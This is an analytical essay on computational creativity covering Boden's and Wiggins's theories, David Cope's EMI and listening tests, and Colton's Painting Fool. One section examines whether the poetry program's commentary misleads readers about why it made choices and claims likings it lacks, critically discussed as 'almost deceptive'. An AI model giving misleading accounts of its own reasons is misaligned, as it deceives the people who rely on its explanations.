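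Suppose next that, under E, only tunes with at least three different notes are valuable. Thirty of the 49 tunes pass, but none of the composer's four does. Wiggins calls this "generative uninspiration". The composer's method also produces nine tunes that break R by ending on some other note, since nothing in the framework requires T to stay within R. Five of those nine have at least three different notes, including C–D–E–F. Wiggins calls producing tunes outside R "aberration". When some of the results are good, he recommends revising R to include the good ones and T to avoid the rest. An ordinary search that produces results outside the rules can therefore lead to a change of rules.

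### Searching for new rules

R and T are written in some language, so a program can search through different versions of them. In the tune example, suppose a rule set either fixes the first note as one of the seven or leaves it free, and treats the last note the same way. That gives 8 × 8 = 64 possible rule sets. A program could start from "first note C, last note C", try similar rule sets, and prefer any that admits valuable tunes the old one excluded. Leaving the last note free would add 270 such tunes. The program would then be exploring a universe of 64 rule sets as the composer explored a universe of tunes. Wiggins concludes that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity "at the meta-level", or one level up. On this view, Boden's methods of dropping and negating constraints are ways of searching the upper level.

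Colton and Wiggins (2012), in *Computational Creativity*, present this as a contribution to Boden's philosophy because it shows how to simplify her account. The simplification does not make the search easier. The example has only 64 rule sets because they can fix only the first and last notes. If any collection of the 2,401 tunes could count as a style, there would be 2²⁴⁰¹ styles, a number with 723 digits. No program could try them all, so finding a good one would depend on a good method for choosing where to look.

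Alan Bundy, who works on programs that prove theorems, had made the same point about levels in *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?* (Bundy, 1994), a commentary on Boden's book in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He noted that a program can treat a grammar as data and use a "metagrammar" to modify it. A metagrammar for mathematical theories might delete old axioms and add new ones. What Boden called real creativity would then be mere novelty, in her sense, at the level of the metagrammar.

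Bundy also had counterexamples in both directions. Larry Wos and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory had used a theorem prover to settle open conjectures in mathematics, sometimes generating millions of intermediate formulas on the way to a proof. The prover searched by brute force and never changed the rules, so by Boden's test it was not really creative. But human mathematicians who prove open conjectures often keep to the existing rules too, and we usually call them creative. The same difficulty came up again with the AI proofs of 2026. In the other direction, anyone can change a mathematical theory by crossing out an axiom at random, which takes no creativity.

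Requiring value rules out most random changes, since hardly any lead to interesting theorems. Bundy thought this requirement was not enough. He suggested asking whether the search had entered a little-explored part of a large and complex space, or whether the searcher had reasoned about its own methods. In the end, he doubted that creativity corresponds to any single family of computational processes.

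### What is left of the distinction

Boden thought transformation was the more impressive kind of creativity, which may be true even if it is a kind of exploration. Wiggins argues that the products alone do not support this. In the tune example, we could change R to "start and end on C, or be the tune C–D–E–F". This changes the rules but adds only one tune. Someone who found an excellent and well-hidden tune among the original 49 might deserve more credit. It is also often hard to tell from outside whether a creator changed R, changed T or just searched well.

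Boden answered in 2009 that exploration keeps all the initial rules of the space, whereas transformation changes some of them. This is correct and compatible with Wiggins's result. Legislators who amend a constitution follow a procedure, but they are still doing something different from passing an ordinary law. Once we specify which rules we mean, it is a matter of fact whether someone changed them.

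But Boden conceded in the same article that there is "no clear-cut distinction" between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it. Every change of rules, however trivial, makes something newly possible, and even amateur painters slightly alter the styles they have learned. She recommended counting such small changes as exploration and judging in each case whether a change was superficial or fundamental, which makes the difference one of degree, not kind.

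Boden describes two art programs that show how much the degree of change can matter in practice. Both make random changes to small programs that draw pictures, and a person picks which pictures will have offspring. Karl Sims allowed large changes, such as putting one whole program inside another. His images often look nothing like their parents, and nobody can steer them towards a consistent style. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, such as altering a number, and got images he could not have imagined but that were still recognisably his own. Boden suggests that a program that made large changes very rarely would be more likely to produce new styles, because it could explore each one for a while before moving on.

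Wiggins preferred to look for the distinction in the creator. He held that true transformation requires the creator to be "in some sense aware" of the rules it applies, because otherwise it could not search for alternatives to them. A lucky, accidental change to a rule would be an example of serendipity.

Some evidence from children supports a requirement like this. Boden cites studies by the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, in which four-year-olds who could draw a man fluently could not, when left to themselves, draw a man with one arm. Ten-year-olds could distort, repeat and leave out parts. Karmiloff-Smith argued that older children have formed an explicit description of a skill that they previously just carried out. Boden adds that most creative programs of the time had no such description of their own rules, so they could only explore.

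Wiggins goes further and connects this requirement with the self-awareness that people say distinguishes an artist from a craftsperson. But a program can open a file containing its own rules and edit it, and nobody would call that self-awareness in the artist's sense. Many programs have a readable description of their own rules, and if more than that is needed, the search through rule sets does not show why.

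Selmer Bringsjord, whose commentary appeared next to Bundy's in 1994, did demand more. He argued that creativity requires consciousness, because an author has to adopt the characters' points of view and can do so only by having a point of view. He also thought this damaged Boden's main project, because if programs merely shuffle symbols, we are unlikely to learn much from them about how anyone came to write *Hamlet*. That does not follow, since a model can explain a process without having every property of the thing it models. His case for consciousness was also weaker than he suggested. It relied partly on three years of failed attempts to build a storytelling program, which might have failed for many other reasons.

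### How deep a change goes

If the difference is one of degree, a theory of transformation needs a way to measure it. Boden said that a change is greater when the constraint being changed plays a deeper part in generating the space. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. It represents a scientific theory as a network in which each node is a constraint, with arrows from each constraint to those it depends on. Axioms are the nodes that depend on no others. The "transformative potential" of a node is the number of other nodes that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

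For example, Newtonian physics treats space and time as absolute, and its formula for momentum, p = mv, depends on that assumption. When Einstein replaced the assumption, physicists had to replace the formula with

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two formulas give almost the same answer.

Schapiro and colleagues prove that the node with the greatest transformative potential is always an axiom. Any node that is not an axiom depends on another node, and everything that depends on the first also depends on the second. The second therefore has at least one more dependent than the first. Repeating this argument eventually leads to an axiom, because the network is finite and has no loops.

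This follows almost directly from how Schapiro and colleagues define the network. It does not mean that every axiom matters more than every rule, since one axiom may support very little while a rule resting on another axiom supports a great deal. It also does not help anyone tell a good change from a bad one. They intend the theory to explain why certain discoveries had such wide effects, not to reconstruct how scientists made them, and they expect it to work best in formal fields such as mathematics.

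Even in mathematics, it can be hard to say which statements are the axioms. In the network, the parallel postulate is treated as an axiom and the 180-degree sum of a triangle's angles as a rule that depends on it. But given Euclid's other assumptions, each implies the other. A geometer could instead start from the angle sum and derive the parallel postulate, which would make the angle sum the axiom and the postulate the dependent rule.

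The same problem arises with the tunes. We described the 49 tunes with the rules "start on C" and "end on C", but the rules "start on C" and "end on the note you started on" pick out the same 49. If we drop "start on C" from each description, the first gives the 343 tunes that end on C, and the second gives the 343 tunes that end where they began, such as G–A–B–G. Only the original 49 are in both. The effect of dropping a constraint therefore depends on how we write the rules, and we cannot tell from the tunes which description is right.

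Graeme Ritchie (2006), in *The transformational creativity hypothesis*, had asked what it would take to test the idea that creativity of the highest kind comes from transforming a conceptual space. He set out what a usable definition of such a space would have to support. Researchers should be able to do five things with it:

- locate an item in the space;
- say how similar two items are;
- work out the space from a set of examples;
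- generate a new item;
- revise the space so that it admits an item it had excluded.

He concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague for anyone to test claims about them, but he did not think this had to stop people from writing creative programs.

Schapiro and colleagues explain how their network could handle each of Ritchie's five operations. For instance, they measure how similar two items are by how many supporting constraints the items share. They write only briefly about working out a space from examples, saying that one can learn or discover which constraints depend on which. The tune example suggests that this operation is the hardest of the five, because even a complete list of examples may fit more than one set of rules. A historian could look for other evidence, such as what composers wrote about their methods or taught their pupils. Ritchie's criticism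 therefore doesn't rule out claims about transformation, but it does mean that they need independent evidence about the rules people were following.

### Who decides what is possible

The rules are often shared by a group rather than held by one person. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden writes that people pick up conceptual spaces from their culture rather than originating them individually. Wiggins similarly treats R as agreed on by a community and T as belonging to the individual. Chemists could accept Kekulé's ring without changing their standards, because they already valued theories that fitted the chemical data. In music, by contrast, many composers went on writing tonal works long after Schoenberg, so he changed the rules for himself and his followers but not for everyone. Wiggins suggests that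 such splits occur when people share an R but have different standards of value, and he leaves open how new work changes those standards.

A harder problem is that changing R cannot produce anything outside U. In the tune example, no change to R will produce C–F sharp–G–C, because F sharp is not among the seven notes. Schoenberg's music, which uses all twelve, is also outside this universe. Wiggins avoids the problem in theory by letting U contain every possible concept, partly so that ideas can pass from one subject to another by analogy. But nobody can write such a universe into a program, because programmers have to choose a representation, and that choice limits what the program can find at any level. Wiggins accepts that when U contains nothing valuable, only the designer can fix it.

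Boden's discussion of an early geometry program gives an example of such a limit. Herbert Gelernter's program had to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The usual proof draws a line down from the top and compares the two halves. Without drawing any line, the program showed that triangle ABC matches triangle ACB, which is the same triangle with its corners listed in a different order. Written down, this is the elegant proof of Pappus, a fourth-century mathematician.

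However, Pappus had imagined lifting the triangle out of the plane and putting it back the other way round. The program stored triangles as lists of letters and had no third dimension to lift them into. It found the proof by brute search, and Boden denies that the program was creative. The program's universe contained the proof but not Pappus's way of seeing it, so no search through the program's rules could have reached his way of seeing it.

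In another of the 1994 commentaries, the philosopher Terry Dartnall doubted that such a universe exists for many works of art. A generative system builds structures by applying rules to basic elements, and he could see no useful sense in which *Hamlet* or Verdi's *Requiem* was a combination of existing elements. *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds* (Dartnall, 2005) quotes the reply that Boden published with the commentaries. She did not understand why he attributed this view to her, since she had repeatedly said that music and plots need "exploratory-transformational creativity".

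Dartnall did not think this answered him. He wanted to know what the elements and rules of the relevant space were, if it was not the space of English word strings. He added that some works have no elements to start with. A sculptor chisels a form out of a block, and someone drawing a face does not take the curve of a cheekbone from a store of curves, because the curve does not exist apart from the cheekbone.

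Wiggins's framework can accommodate the drawing, because the members of U need not be built from separate parts. A drawing could be a point in a continuous space of all possible lines. But this concedes much of Dartnall's point, since placing a portrait in that space explains no more about it than placing *Hamlet* among all strings of English words explains about the play. The useful part of an explanation has to come from R, T and E, which nobody had written down for works like these.

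### Levels without end, and whether search creates anything

If changing the rules is a search one level up, could another search change the rules of that search, and so on? Wiggins left this question for later work. McGregor, Wiggins and Purver (2014), in *Computational Creativity*, argue that this leads to an infinite regress. If a system becomes truly creative only when it changes the space it is searching, it needs a second space from which to pick the change, and by the same standard it should be able to change that space too. They compare this to the homunculus problem in the philosophy of mind. If we explain seeing by a little observer inside the head who looks at mental pictures, we then have to explain how the observer sees.

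The regress is a serious problem for the view that a search with fixed rules can never be creative. Every finite system has a highest level of rules that it does not change. In the evolutionary art programs, that level is the procedure for making random changes, which Boden describes as altering other rules while remaining the same itself. If human minds are finite too, this view would imply that nobody has ever been creative. The regress does not affect the more modest claim that some creative people change the rules of their art or science. Schoenberg, for example, could drop the home key without changing his way of changing rules.

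McGregor and colleagues have a further reason for moving creativity up a level. They hold that a program discovers, rather than generates, whatever it finds in a well-defined search space. They connect this with American copyright law, citing a 1991 Supreme Court decision about a telephone directory that distinguished creation from discovery. They propose that creativity consists in shaping the space. But if Wiggins is right that a new rule set is also found by searching, it too would be a discovery, and moving up a level would not help.

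The better reply is that something can belong to a space without being merely discovered. Any novel of 100,000 words is one of a finite number of strings of that length, yet we still say that its author created it. Before anyone had written C–D–E–F, heard it or preferred it to the others, it belonged to U only as one of the possible combinations. Kepler's third law, by contrast, was a discovery, because the planets' orbits already fit it before he was born.

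## Experiments in Musical Intelligence: is convincing music enough?

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, thought that most great Western music was a combination of existing elements, whereas Dartnall could see no useful sense in which this was true of Verdi's *Requiem*. On his web page *Experiments in Musical Intelligence*, Cope wrote that composers recombine the twelve pitches of the scale as writers recombine the letters of the alphabet, and that the secret lies in how subtly they do it. His program of the same name, EMI for short, produced pieces in the styles of Bach, Mozart, Chopin and others, and listeners sometimes mistook them for the composers' own work. EMI cast doubt on whether people who are moved by a piece of music can conclude, as many do, that a creative mind must have made it.

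### How the program composed

Cope began in 1981 because he had composer's block. He wanted a program that could supply the next note or the next ten bars in his style, but he knew too little about his style to describe it, so he turned to classical composers. His first attempt followed textbook rules about how the voices in a piece may move together. Most of the results were correct but lifeless, and each new style needed a new set of rules. He then rewrote the program to work from scores.

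An eighteenth-century precedent is a musical dice game credited to Mozart, in which the player throws two dice to choose each of 16 bars from 11 alternatives. The game allows 11¹⁶, or about 46 quadrillion, different pieces, which all make sense because the composer wrote the bars to be interchangeable. Ordinary music is harder to recombine. When Cope shuffled single beats from two Mozart sonatas, he got "musical gibberish".

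Cope explained in *Recombinant Music* (1991) how the program avoids this. It first looks for what he called signatures, which are patterns that recur in a composer's works and help listeners to recognise the style. Composers vary their own patterns, so the program compares the distances between successive notes instead of the notes themselves. Cope illustrated this with two bars from a Mozart sonata:

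| | Notes | Distance from each note to the next, in semitones |
|---|---|---|
| Bar 1 | C C B C E C♯ D | 0, −1, +1, +4, −3, +1 |
| Bar 2 | (rest) D C♯ D F D♯ E | 0, −1, +1, +3, −2, +1 |

The bars share fewer than half their pitches, but the distances never differ by more than one semitone. If the program allows differences of that size, the bars match. If they had come from two different works, the pattern would count as a signature. Most of the signatures Cope found were at least two beats long and came near the ends of phrases. The program can move a signature into another key, but keeps its shape and its place in the phrase.

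The program cuts up the rest of the music more freely and labels each fragment with its function. A chord's function might be to sound like home or to create an expectation of returning there. A label can also record where in a phrase the fragment came from and what kind of accompaniment it had. The program stores fragments with the same label together.

To compose, the program takes the sequence of labels from one of the original works and fills each place with a fragment picked at random from the matching store. It then shifts the fragments up or down so that the voices connect. In Mozart's case, this means the melody mostly moves by small steps. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter, one of Copycat's designers, compares the method to a jigsaw puzzle. Each piece has to fit the shape of its neighbours, and its image has to make sense at that point in the picture.

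The program therefore never needs to work out why Mozart followed one chord with another, because it takes the order of the chords from a Mozart score. This avoids much of the difficulty Ritchie raised about working out a conceptual space from examples. It also makes EMI a harder case than BACON for anyone who thinks that a creator must not copy, because EMI works only with other people's music, while BACON had no access to Kepler's law. Cope wrote that, apart from the obvious signatures, it was "virtually impossible" to say for certain where each element of a finished piece came from, but an element is still copied even if nobody can trace it. A better defence is that a collage can be original as a whole even if every scrap in it has a source. Cope (1999), in *Facing the Music*, adds that composers have quoted themselves and each other for centuries.

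### The Oregon concert

In October 1997, Hofstadter presided over a contest at the University of Oregon, which Johnson (1997) described in *Music by the numbers*, a *New York Times* report. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces: one by Bach, one by EMI in Bach's style, and one, also in Bach's style, by her husband Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. Asked to say which was which, the audience decided that EMI's piece was the genuine Bach and that Larson's was the computer's. Larson said he found it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people.

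When people had performed EMI's music, the critic Stephen Smoliar gave the performers much of the credit. When Cope released an album played by a computer-controlled piano, reviewers complained that it sounded stiff. Having one pianist play all three pieces at Oregon was a sensible way to avoid both objections. But Kerner presumably knew which piece was her husband's, and she may not have played all three with equal conviction.

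Johnson does not give the size of the audience or the number of votes for each piece. The numbers matter because a listener guessing at random would pick EMI's piece as the Bach one time in three. If the votes were close to evenly split, a handful of people could have decided the outcome. A bigger audience would have fixed that problem, but the contest also used only one piece by each composer. Even a thousand listeners could have shown only that this piece by EMI passed for Bach more easily than this piece by Bach, not how the rest of EMI's output would do.

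Other informal tests gave mixed results. Hofstadter usually played a few short pieces in his lectures, some by Bach and some by EMI, and about two-thirds of the audience picked out the genuine Bach. But at the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory teachers thought EMI's mazurka was by Chopin and Chopin's was by the computer.

A single success, such as the Oregon result, is enough to refute the strong claim that no program could write a piece that a roomful of people would take for Bach. But it is weak evidence of how often EMI succeeded, and short pieces probably helped. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach to him, but that twenty or thirty seconds made no sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. The method would explain this, since the program carefully checks that each fragment fits the next but has only a list of labels to guide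 the overall direction of the piece.

### Whose soul is in the music?

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that a program would have to "wander around the world on its own" and feel what it is to be alive before it could write music like the great composers'. In 1995 he played an EMI mazurka. He found a few glitches, but the piece seemed to him new, nostalgic and recognisably like Chopin, even though he knew that the program had never heard a note or had an emotion.

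Hofstadter set out the problem at length in an essay called "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye" and more briefly in *Sounds Like Bach*. He had always taken Chopin's music as a message from one soul to another, yet EMI's mazurka affected him in a similar way even though EMI had no soul. There are three ways to resolve this problem, and they can be combined.

One possibility is that music carries less of a soul than Hofstadter had thought. He divides this into three fears: that Chopin is shallower than he had believed, that all music is, or that the human mind is. He was already convinced that people are machines of a kind, but it upset him that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might produce the same effect.

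Another is that EMI borrows the soul from the composers it copies. Hofstadter told Johnson that his only comfort was that EMI depends on mimicry and does not generate its own style, but he did not find this very comforting, because human composers may also work largely by rearranging familiar phrases. But EMI borrows more than phrases. Cope's shuffled Mozart was gibberish although Mozart had written every beat, so the effect must also depend on the order of the fragments, and EMI takes much of that order from a Mozart score too. This seems to me the best explanation of EMI's successes, and it also explains why they tend not to last beyond half a minute.

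Cope preferred to say that the listener supplies the soul. When he looks at the notes and hears them played, he writes in *Facing the Music*, "the soul I hear, if indeed I hear one, is my own." He thought music might be powerful because it is vague and means different things to different people. His example was Solresol, a nineteenth-century language of musical notes in which every phrase had a definite meaning. It was popular for a time, but people eventually preferred music without fixed meanings. Cope also found that listeners who had been moved by EMI's music often denied having been moved once he told them where it came from.

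Listeners surely contribute something, but if they contributed everything, the gibberish would have moved them too, and we could learn nothing about Chopin from his own mazurkas either.

A beautiful piece of music is good evidence of a creative mind only if such pieces rarely come about without one. That was a safe assumption before programs like EMI. If the borrowing explanation is correct, the assumption is still partly right, because someone with a creative mind had to write the mazurkas that EMI took apart. But we can no longer infer that whoever or whatever assembled the new piece had such a mind.

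### What the program explains

We could choose between these explanations more easily if we knew which parts of EMI were responsible for its successes. Cope's descriptions leave this unclear. In the 1991 article, for instance, the program has adjustable settings for how closely two patterns must match. If they are too strict, it misses signatures, and if they are too loose, it accepts patterns that are not distinctive. Somebody has to judge when the settings are right, and Cope had spent years listening to this music. He also admits that he prescribed the form of a Mozart-style movement he printed as an example. So some of what sounds like Mozart may be due to Cope's own judgment.

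Cope returned to the subject in his 2005 book *Computer Models of Musical Creativity*. In a severe review, *Computer Models of Musical Creativity?*, Jordanous (2011) complains that Cope ignores much of the research on creativity. She also objects that he derived a Beethoven symphony from Beethoven's earlier works without allowing for how much the composer's style changed over his life. She quotes Cope's concession that EMI "was never meant to model musical creativity", and wonders why it then appears so often in a book on that subject.

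Cope's stated aim in 1991 was to understand how listeners recognise a style, and EMI provides a hypothesis, that they rely heavily on signatures. Switching off the protection of signatures and checking whether listeners still hear Mozart would test it. A convincing piece by the complete program cannot settle the matter, because it does not show which ingredient convinced people.

### Judging the product alone

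Some people would say that a work is creative if it is new and good, however it came about. The psychologist Teresa Amabile gave this view a practical form, in which a product is creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. This is roughly how we treat people, since we praise a sonata without examining the composer's brain.

There is also a case for blind tests, which prevent judges from letting what they know about the music's origin affect their verdict. In 1989, a local critic reviewed a concert of EMI's music two weeks before it took place. He admitted he had never heard anything by the program and added that he did not want to. When Cope looked for a record company, one told him the music was classical because of its style, others said it could not be classical because it was new, and a computer-music group said it was not computer music because it did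 not sound like it.

Such tests take their name from Alan Turing, who proposed that a machine should count as thinking if an interrogator could not tell its conversation from a person's. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had insisted that a machine's sonnet or concerto must come from what it thought and felt, and not from "the chance fall of symbols". EMI, which picks fragments at random, is close to what he was ruling out. Turing replied that by Jefferson's standard we could not be sure that anyone else had a mind. But Turing's own test was harder to pass than a listening test, because the examiner could ask questions. He imagined an examiner asking the author of a sonnet why one phrase would not do as well as another, which EMI could not have answered.

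Alison Pease and Simon Colton argued in 2011 against relying on Turing-style tests in computational creativity, and Colton and Wiggins made a similar case the following year. They accept that blind comparisons are useful while someone is building a system, but think these comparisons may measure the wrong thing, namely what people like best when they don't know how it was made. In modern art, the process matters at least as much as the product. They also object that blind tests reward pastiche, and that comparing programs with people draws attention away from kinds of creativity that people don't have.

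The complaint about pastiche applies to the Oregon contest. The winner was whoever sounded most like Bach, so Schoenberg would have lost. Guessing the composer measures how typical a piece is of a style, while the standard definition of creativity requires novelty and value. An imitation can also be too typical. Colton and Wiggins mention CHORAL, Kemal Ebcioğlu's program for harmonising hymn tunes, whose work experts could tell from Bach's, often because it was too quirkily like his. If the Oregon vote had been a test for creative minds, it would have missed Larson's and credited Experiments in Musical Intelligence with one it didn't have.

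These are objections to asking who made a piece. Amabile's judges would instead rate how creative it is, and could do so without knowing who made it. Such ratings are a fairer test of the view that only the product matters.

Blind comparisons have become much larger since Oregon. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. The readers identified the source correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, which is slightly below chance and, with more than 16,000 judgements, very unlikely to be bad luck. Another group of 696 people rated the machine's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that inexperienced poetry readers prefer verse that is easy to understand, and take the difficulty of the human poems as a sign that a machine wrote them.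 The study is good evidence about those readers, but it cannot show that the poems would satisfy experts, and like the Oregon concert it tested only imitation.

A more basic objection is that even a perfect score would not be enough. Gaut imagines someone who accidentally knocks over pots of paint, which spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful, original picture. Judges who didn't know how it was made would admire it, but the person was not being creative. Supporters of the product view can accept this by saying that the picture is creative although nobody was, but then we cannot infer anything about its maker from the quality of the work.

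In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) suggest that when we call something creative, we infer that it is organised in a way that gives it the ability to produce other new, valuable and surprising things. A finished work is evidence of this ability but not proof. A good picture made by spilling paint is weak evidence, because nobody expects a second spill to make another. A long run of good mazurkas would be much stronger evidence, provided nobody had picked them from a thousand bad ones. It would rule out luck, but it would not show how much of the ability was EMI's and how much was Chopin's. Finding that out would require giving EMI less of Chopin's music and seeing what it could still do.

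## The Painting Fool: does creativity depend on what the audience believes?

Simon Colton, the British computer scientist who objected to blind tests partly because they hide how a work was made, has been developing a program called The Painting Fool since 2001. He hopes people will one day take it seriously as an artist, and he designed much of it to show audiences the abilities they expect of one. His approach raises the question of whether creativity is a property of the maker or something observers attribute to it.

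### What the art-lover wanted to know

Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, imagines an art-lover at an exhibition called "Dots 2008". Two artists show him paintings that both look like random dots. The first explains that each dot stands for a friend, with its colour showing the artist's feelings and its position showing how close they are. The second mixed random colours and dabbed them on. A week later the art-lover comes back to buy the first painting. Neither artist is there and he can't tell the paintings apart, so he buys neither.

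Colton thinks the art-lover's preference is perfectly reasonable. When people find out how an artist made a work, they judge the effort, ingenuity and skill that went into it. One could object that the art-lover may simply like pictures about friendship, which has little to do with creativity. The story is also a problem for the view that only the audience's beliefs matter. The art-lover could have picked a painting, persuaded himself it was the right one and enjoyed it just as much, but he cared which painting really was about the artist's friends.

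Most people assume that software is not creative, and Colton argues that this traps programs in a vicious circle. People think less of a picture because a program made it, and then treat their low opinion of the picture as proof that the program is not creative. To break the circle, he proposes that a program must display skill, appreciation and imagination. A painter without skill would never produce anything, one without appreciation would never produce anything of value, and one without imagination would produce only pastiches. He compares the three to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing.

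By this standard, Colton denied that AARON, the artist Harold Cohen's painting program, was creative. It invented scenes and painted them skilfully, but it had no notion of the value of its pictures, and Cohen decided each morning which ones to keep. Colton was willing to call another program creative because it detected the important parts of a photograph and turned the photograph into a cubist picture. It is odd that a program that needs a photograph passes while one that invents its own scenes fails, and the verdict depends heavily on what we count as appreciation.

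### Building the three legs

Colton began with skill. The Painting Fool divides a digital photograph into regions of colour and fills them with simulated strokes of paint, pastel or pencil. People can watch the strokes appear one by one, and Colton believed they valued the pictures more as a result, although he had only anecdotal evidence.

For appreciation, he added about fifty painting styles, each tagged with an emotion. The tag "happy", for example, selected vivid colours and slapdash brushwork. He then connected the program to a vision system that detected a sitter's emotion from a short video, so the program could choose a suitable style.

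For imagination, Colton used HR, his program for inventing mathematical concepts, to write formulas for scoring city skylines. The Painting Fool then evolved scenes that scored well. Colton and Wiggins report that one of HR's ten formulas favoured more buildings in the centre, and the result, which nobody had asked for, was a city with buildings on top of each other.

In 2008 Colton admitted that the program did not yet show all three kinds of behaviour at once. An exhibition in Paris in July 2013 combined more of them. Colton and Ventura, in *You Can't Know my Mind*, describe what happened when a visitor sat down for a portrait:

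1. The program had been scoring articles from *The Guardian* by how positive or negative their words were. The average for ten recent articles determined which of six "moods" it was in.
2. In the most negative mood, it did not paint. It gave the sitter a printed explanation that quoted a phrase from the gloomiest article.
3. In any other mood, it chose an adjective such as "bright" or "bleary", asked for a suitable expression and took the sitter's picture.
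4. It applied one of 1,000 image filters to make a sketch that fitted the adjective, and then drew or painted a portrait from the sketch.
5. A neural network scored how well the adjective fitted the sketch and the portrait. The program printed a comparison on the back of the portrait and used the result when choosing materials for later sitters.

*The Painting Fool Sees!*, by Colton, Halskov and colleagues, describes how the program judged a portrait by comparing its score with the sketch's. If the sketch scored 0.60 for "bleary", a portrait that scored between 0.57 and 0.63 was satisfactory, one above 0.63 was a success, and one above 0.66 was a great achievement. From these comparisons the program learned that pencils were better for bleary portraits and paints for busy ones.

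This self-assessment is the most convincing part of the design, because it affects what the program does next. But the appreciation is narrow, because the networks respond to general features of colour, lighting, texture and shape, and can barely detect what a picture is about. Colton's group took the networks from another program, DARCI, and kept only 65 of the 236. They discarded most of the others because the scores hardly varied from one picture to the next.

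The refusals attracted more attention. Colton, Cook and colleagues report in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops* that the program refused roughly one in six attempts and that the sitters were often shocked. According to the computing magazine cs4fn, it several times turned away VIPs whom its makers badly wanted it to paint. This shows that the makers could not predict what would happen in a given session. But they had decided in advance that sufficiently bad news would lead to a refusal, so the refusals are not evidence that the program wanted anything.

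Colton and Ventura did not test how visitors reacted, but they asked dozens of visitors for a good reason to call the software uncreative and report that nobody gave a salient one. This is weak evidence, because the visitors had seen posters explaining the program's "intentionality" and "reflection", and the people asking had made the program. Visitors who couldn't think of an objection may also have had no reason to call the program creative.

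### A poem that comes with an explanation

Colton also wanted programs to explain their work. In 2011, he proposed the FACE model with John Charnley and Alison Pease. The model describes programs in terms of four kinds of thing they can produce. In 2012, Colton, Goodwin and Veale built a program to produce all four and described it in *Full-FACE Poetry Generation*.

| | What the program produces | In the poetry program |
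|---|---|---|
| **F**raming | information that puts the work in context | a commentary on the poem |
| **A**esthetic | a way of judging the results | one or two measures of quality |
| **C**oncept | a general form for the results | a template for the stanzas and lines |
| **E**xample | a finished work | the poem |

The program compares the past day's *Guardian* articles with its whole collection to determine whether the news is good or bad. It then picks one of the five happiest or saddest articles, extracts key phrases and combines them with similes from the internet. An article about the centenary of South Africa's African National Congress mentioned a man in blue overalls, and the resulting poem contains the phrase "blueberry-blue overalls". The program can score its poems on how well they suit the mood, how relevant they are to the article, how lyrical they are and how flamboyant their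 vocabulary is. It writes 1,000 poems, keeps the one that ranks highest on the measures it has selected, and inserts facts about the process into commentary templates that people wrote.

The model records which kinds of thing a program produces, but not how well it produces them, so selecting from four ready-made measures counts as inventing an aesthetic. The extra abilities also didn't improve the poems. Colton and Wiggins acknowledge that a simpler version, which just filled in templates, wrote what people would consider better poetry. They call this the "latent heat" effect, after the way melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. A program can take over more of its programmer's work for some time before its output improves.

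### Is the explanation honest?

The commentary on one of the poems, which is based on a report of a violent attack in Rochdale, includes the sentence "I decided to focus on mood and lyricism". The program did use those two measures, but under the rules that Colton and his co-authors describe, it could select lyricism only when choosing its measures at random. So the sentence is accurate about what the program did, but misleading about why. The commentary also includes a claim to like how "attack" and "snake" sound together, but nothing in the program corresponds to liking.

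McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the program's appeal to intentions "might almost be described as deceptive", though they added that the deception is transparent and that few observers are likely to believe it. They agreed with Colton that people look for signs of an inner life when they judge creativity. But they thought a program should develop internal representations as it searches for ideas, and that observers should be able to find these by examining the program. They suggested two kinds of system that might have such representations, but did not build either.

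The defence that the deception is transparent causes a problem for Colton. The commentary can hardly persuade people that the program had intentions unless they believe it, and if they believe it, it has misled them. Colton and Wiggins made the problem worse by proposing that such commentaries might include elements of fiction.

One of Colton's replies is that programs start at a disadvantage. People who know nothing about a poet imagine a life and motives for that person, often romantic ones, but they imagine an unfamiliar program as cold and mechanical, so the program has to supply the missing context. He also wanted audiences to know that a computer had made the work. In the 2014 paper, Colton and colleagues compare human and computer poems to teardrops and acid drops, which look the same but affect people differently. They suggest treating a computer poem as a different kind of object,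 made up of a text and its commentary.

The best reply to the charge of deception is that a program's choices should be unpredictable but traceable. Colton found that people lost interest when they learned that a surprising result came from a random number generator. At the Paris exhibition, the program's mood depended on a chain of articles that nobody could foresee but anyone could check afterwards. When it turned a sitter away, it stated that it had used no random numbers in the decision. Such an explanation can be true, although the word "mood" still suggests more than an average of word scores.

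Colton, Pease and Saunders (2018) proposed in *Issues of Authenticity in Autonomously Creative Systems* that a lack of authenticity would be a major limit on creative software in the arts. A later suggestion was that programs should record their own daily existence and make art about that, rather than borrow human concerns. This is a sensible response, but it gives up the idea that managing the audience's impressions could be enough. A work's authenticity depends on how the work relates to its maker, which a more persuasive commentary cannot change.

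Colton and Pérez Ferrer (2026) say in *Twenty-Five Years of The Painting Fool Project* that the art world does not yet take the program seriously as an artist, and that it is still reasonable to credit the programmer more than the program. Television crews showed the program's pictures to artists once in Paris and once in Beijing, and both times the artists called them "cold".

### What labels do to judgements

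In a 2022 survey by the philosopher Caterina Moruzzi, ratings of agency and creativity were positively correlated. This could be because people accept something like the agency condition, or because people who are impressed by a system rate it highly on everything.

Experiments that change only what people are told are better evidence of cause and effect. In four experiments with 2,039 people, Federico Magni, Jiyoung Park and Melody Chao (2023) told some participants that a product came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The AI label lowered ratings of creativity in some cases but not others. Participants consistently thought the AI had put in less effort, which helped explain the lower ratings. Effort was also on Colton's list of what audiences look for.

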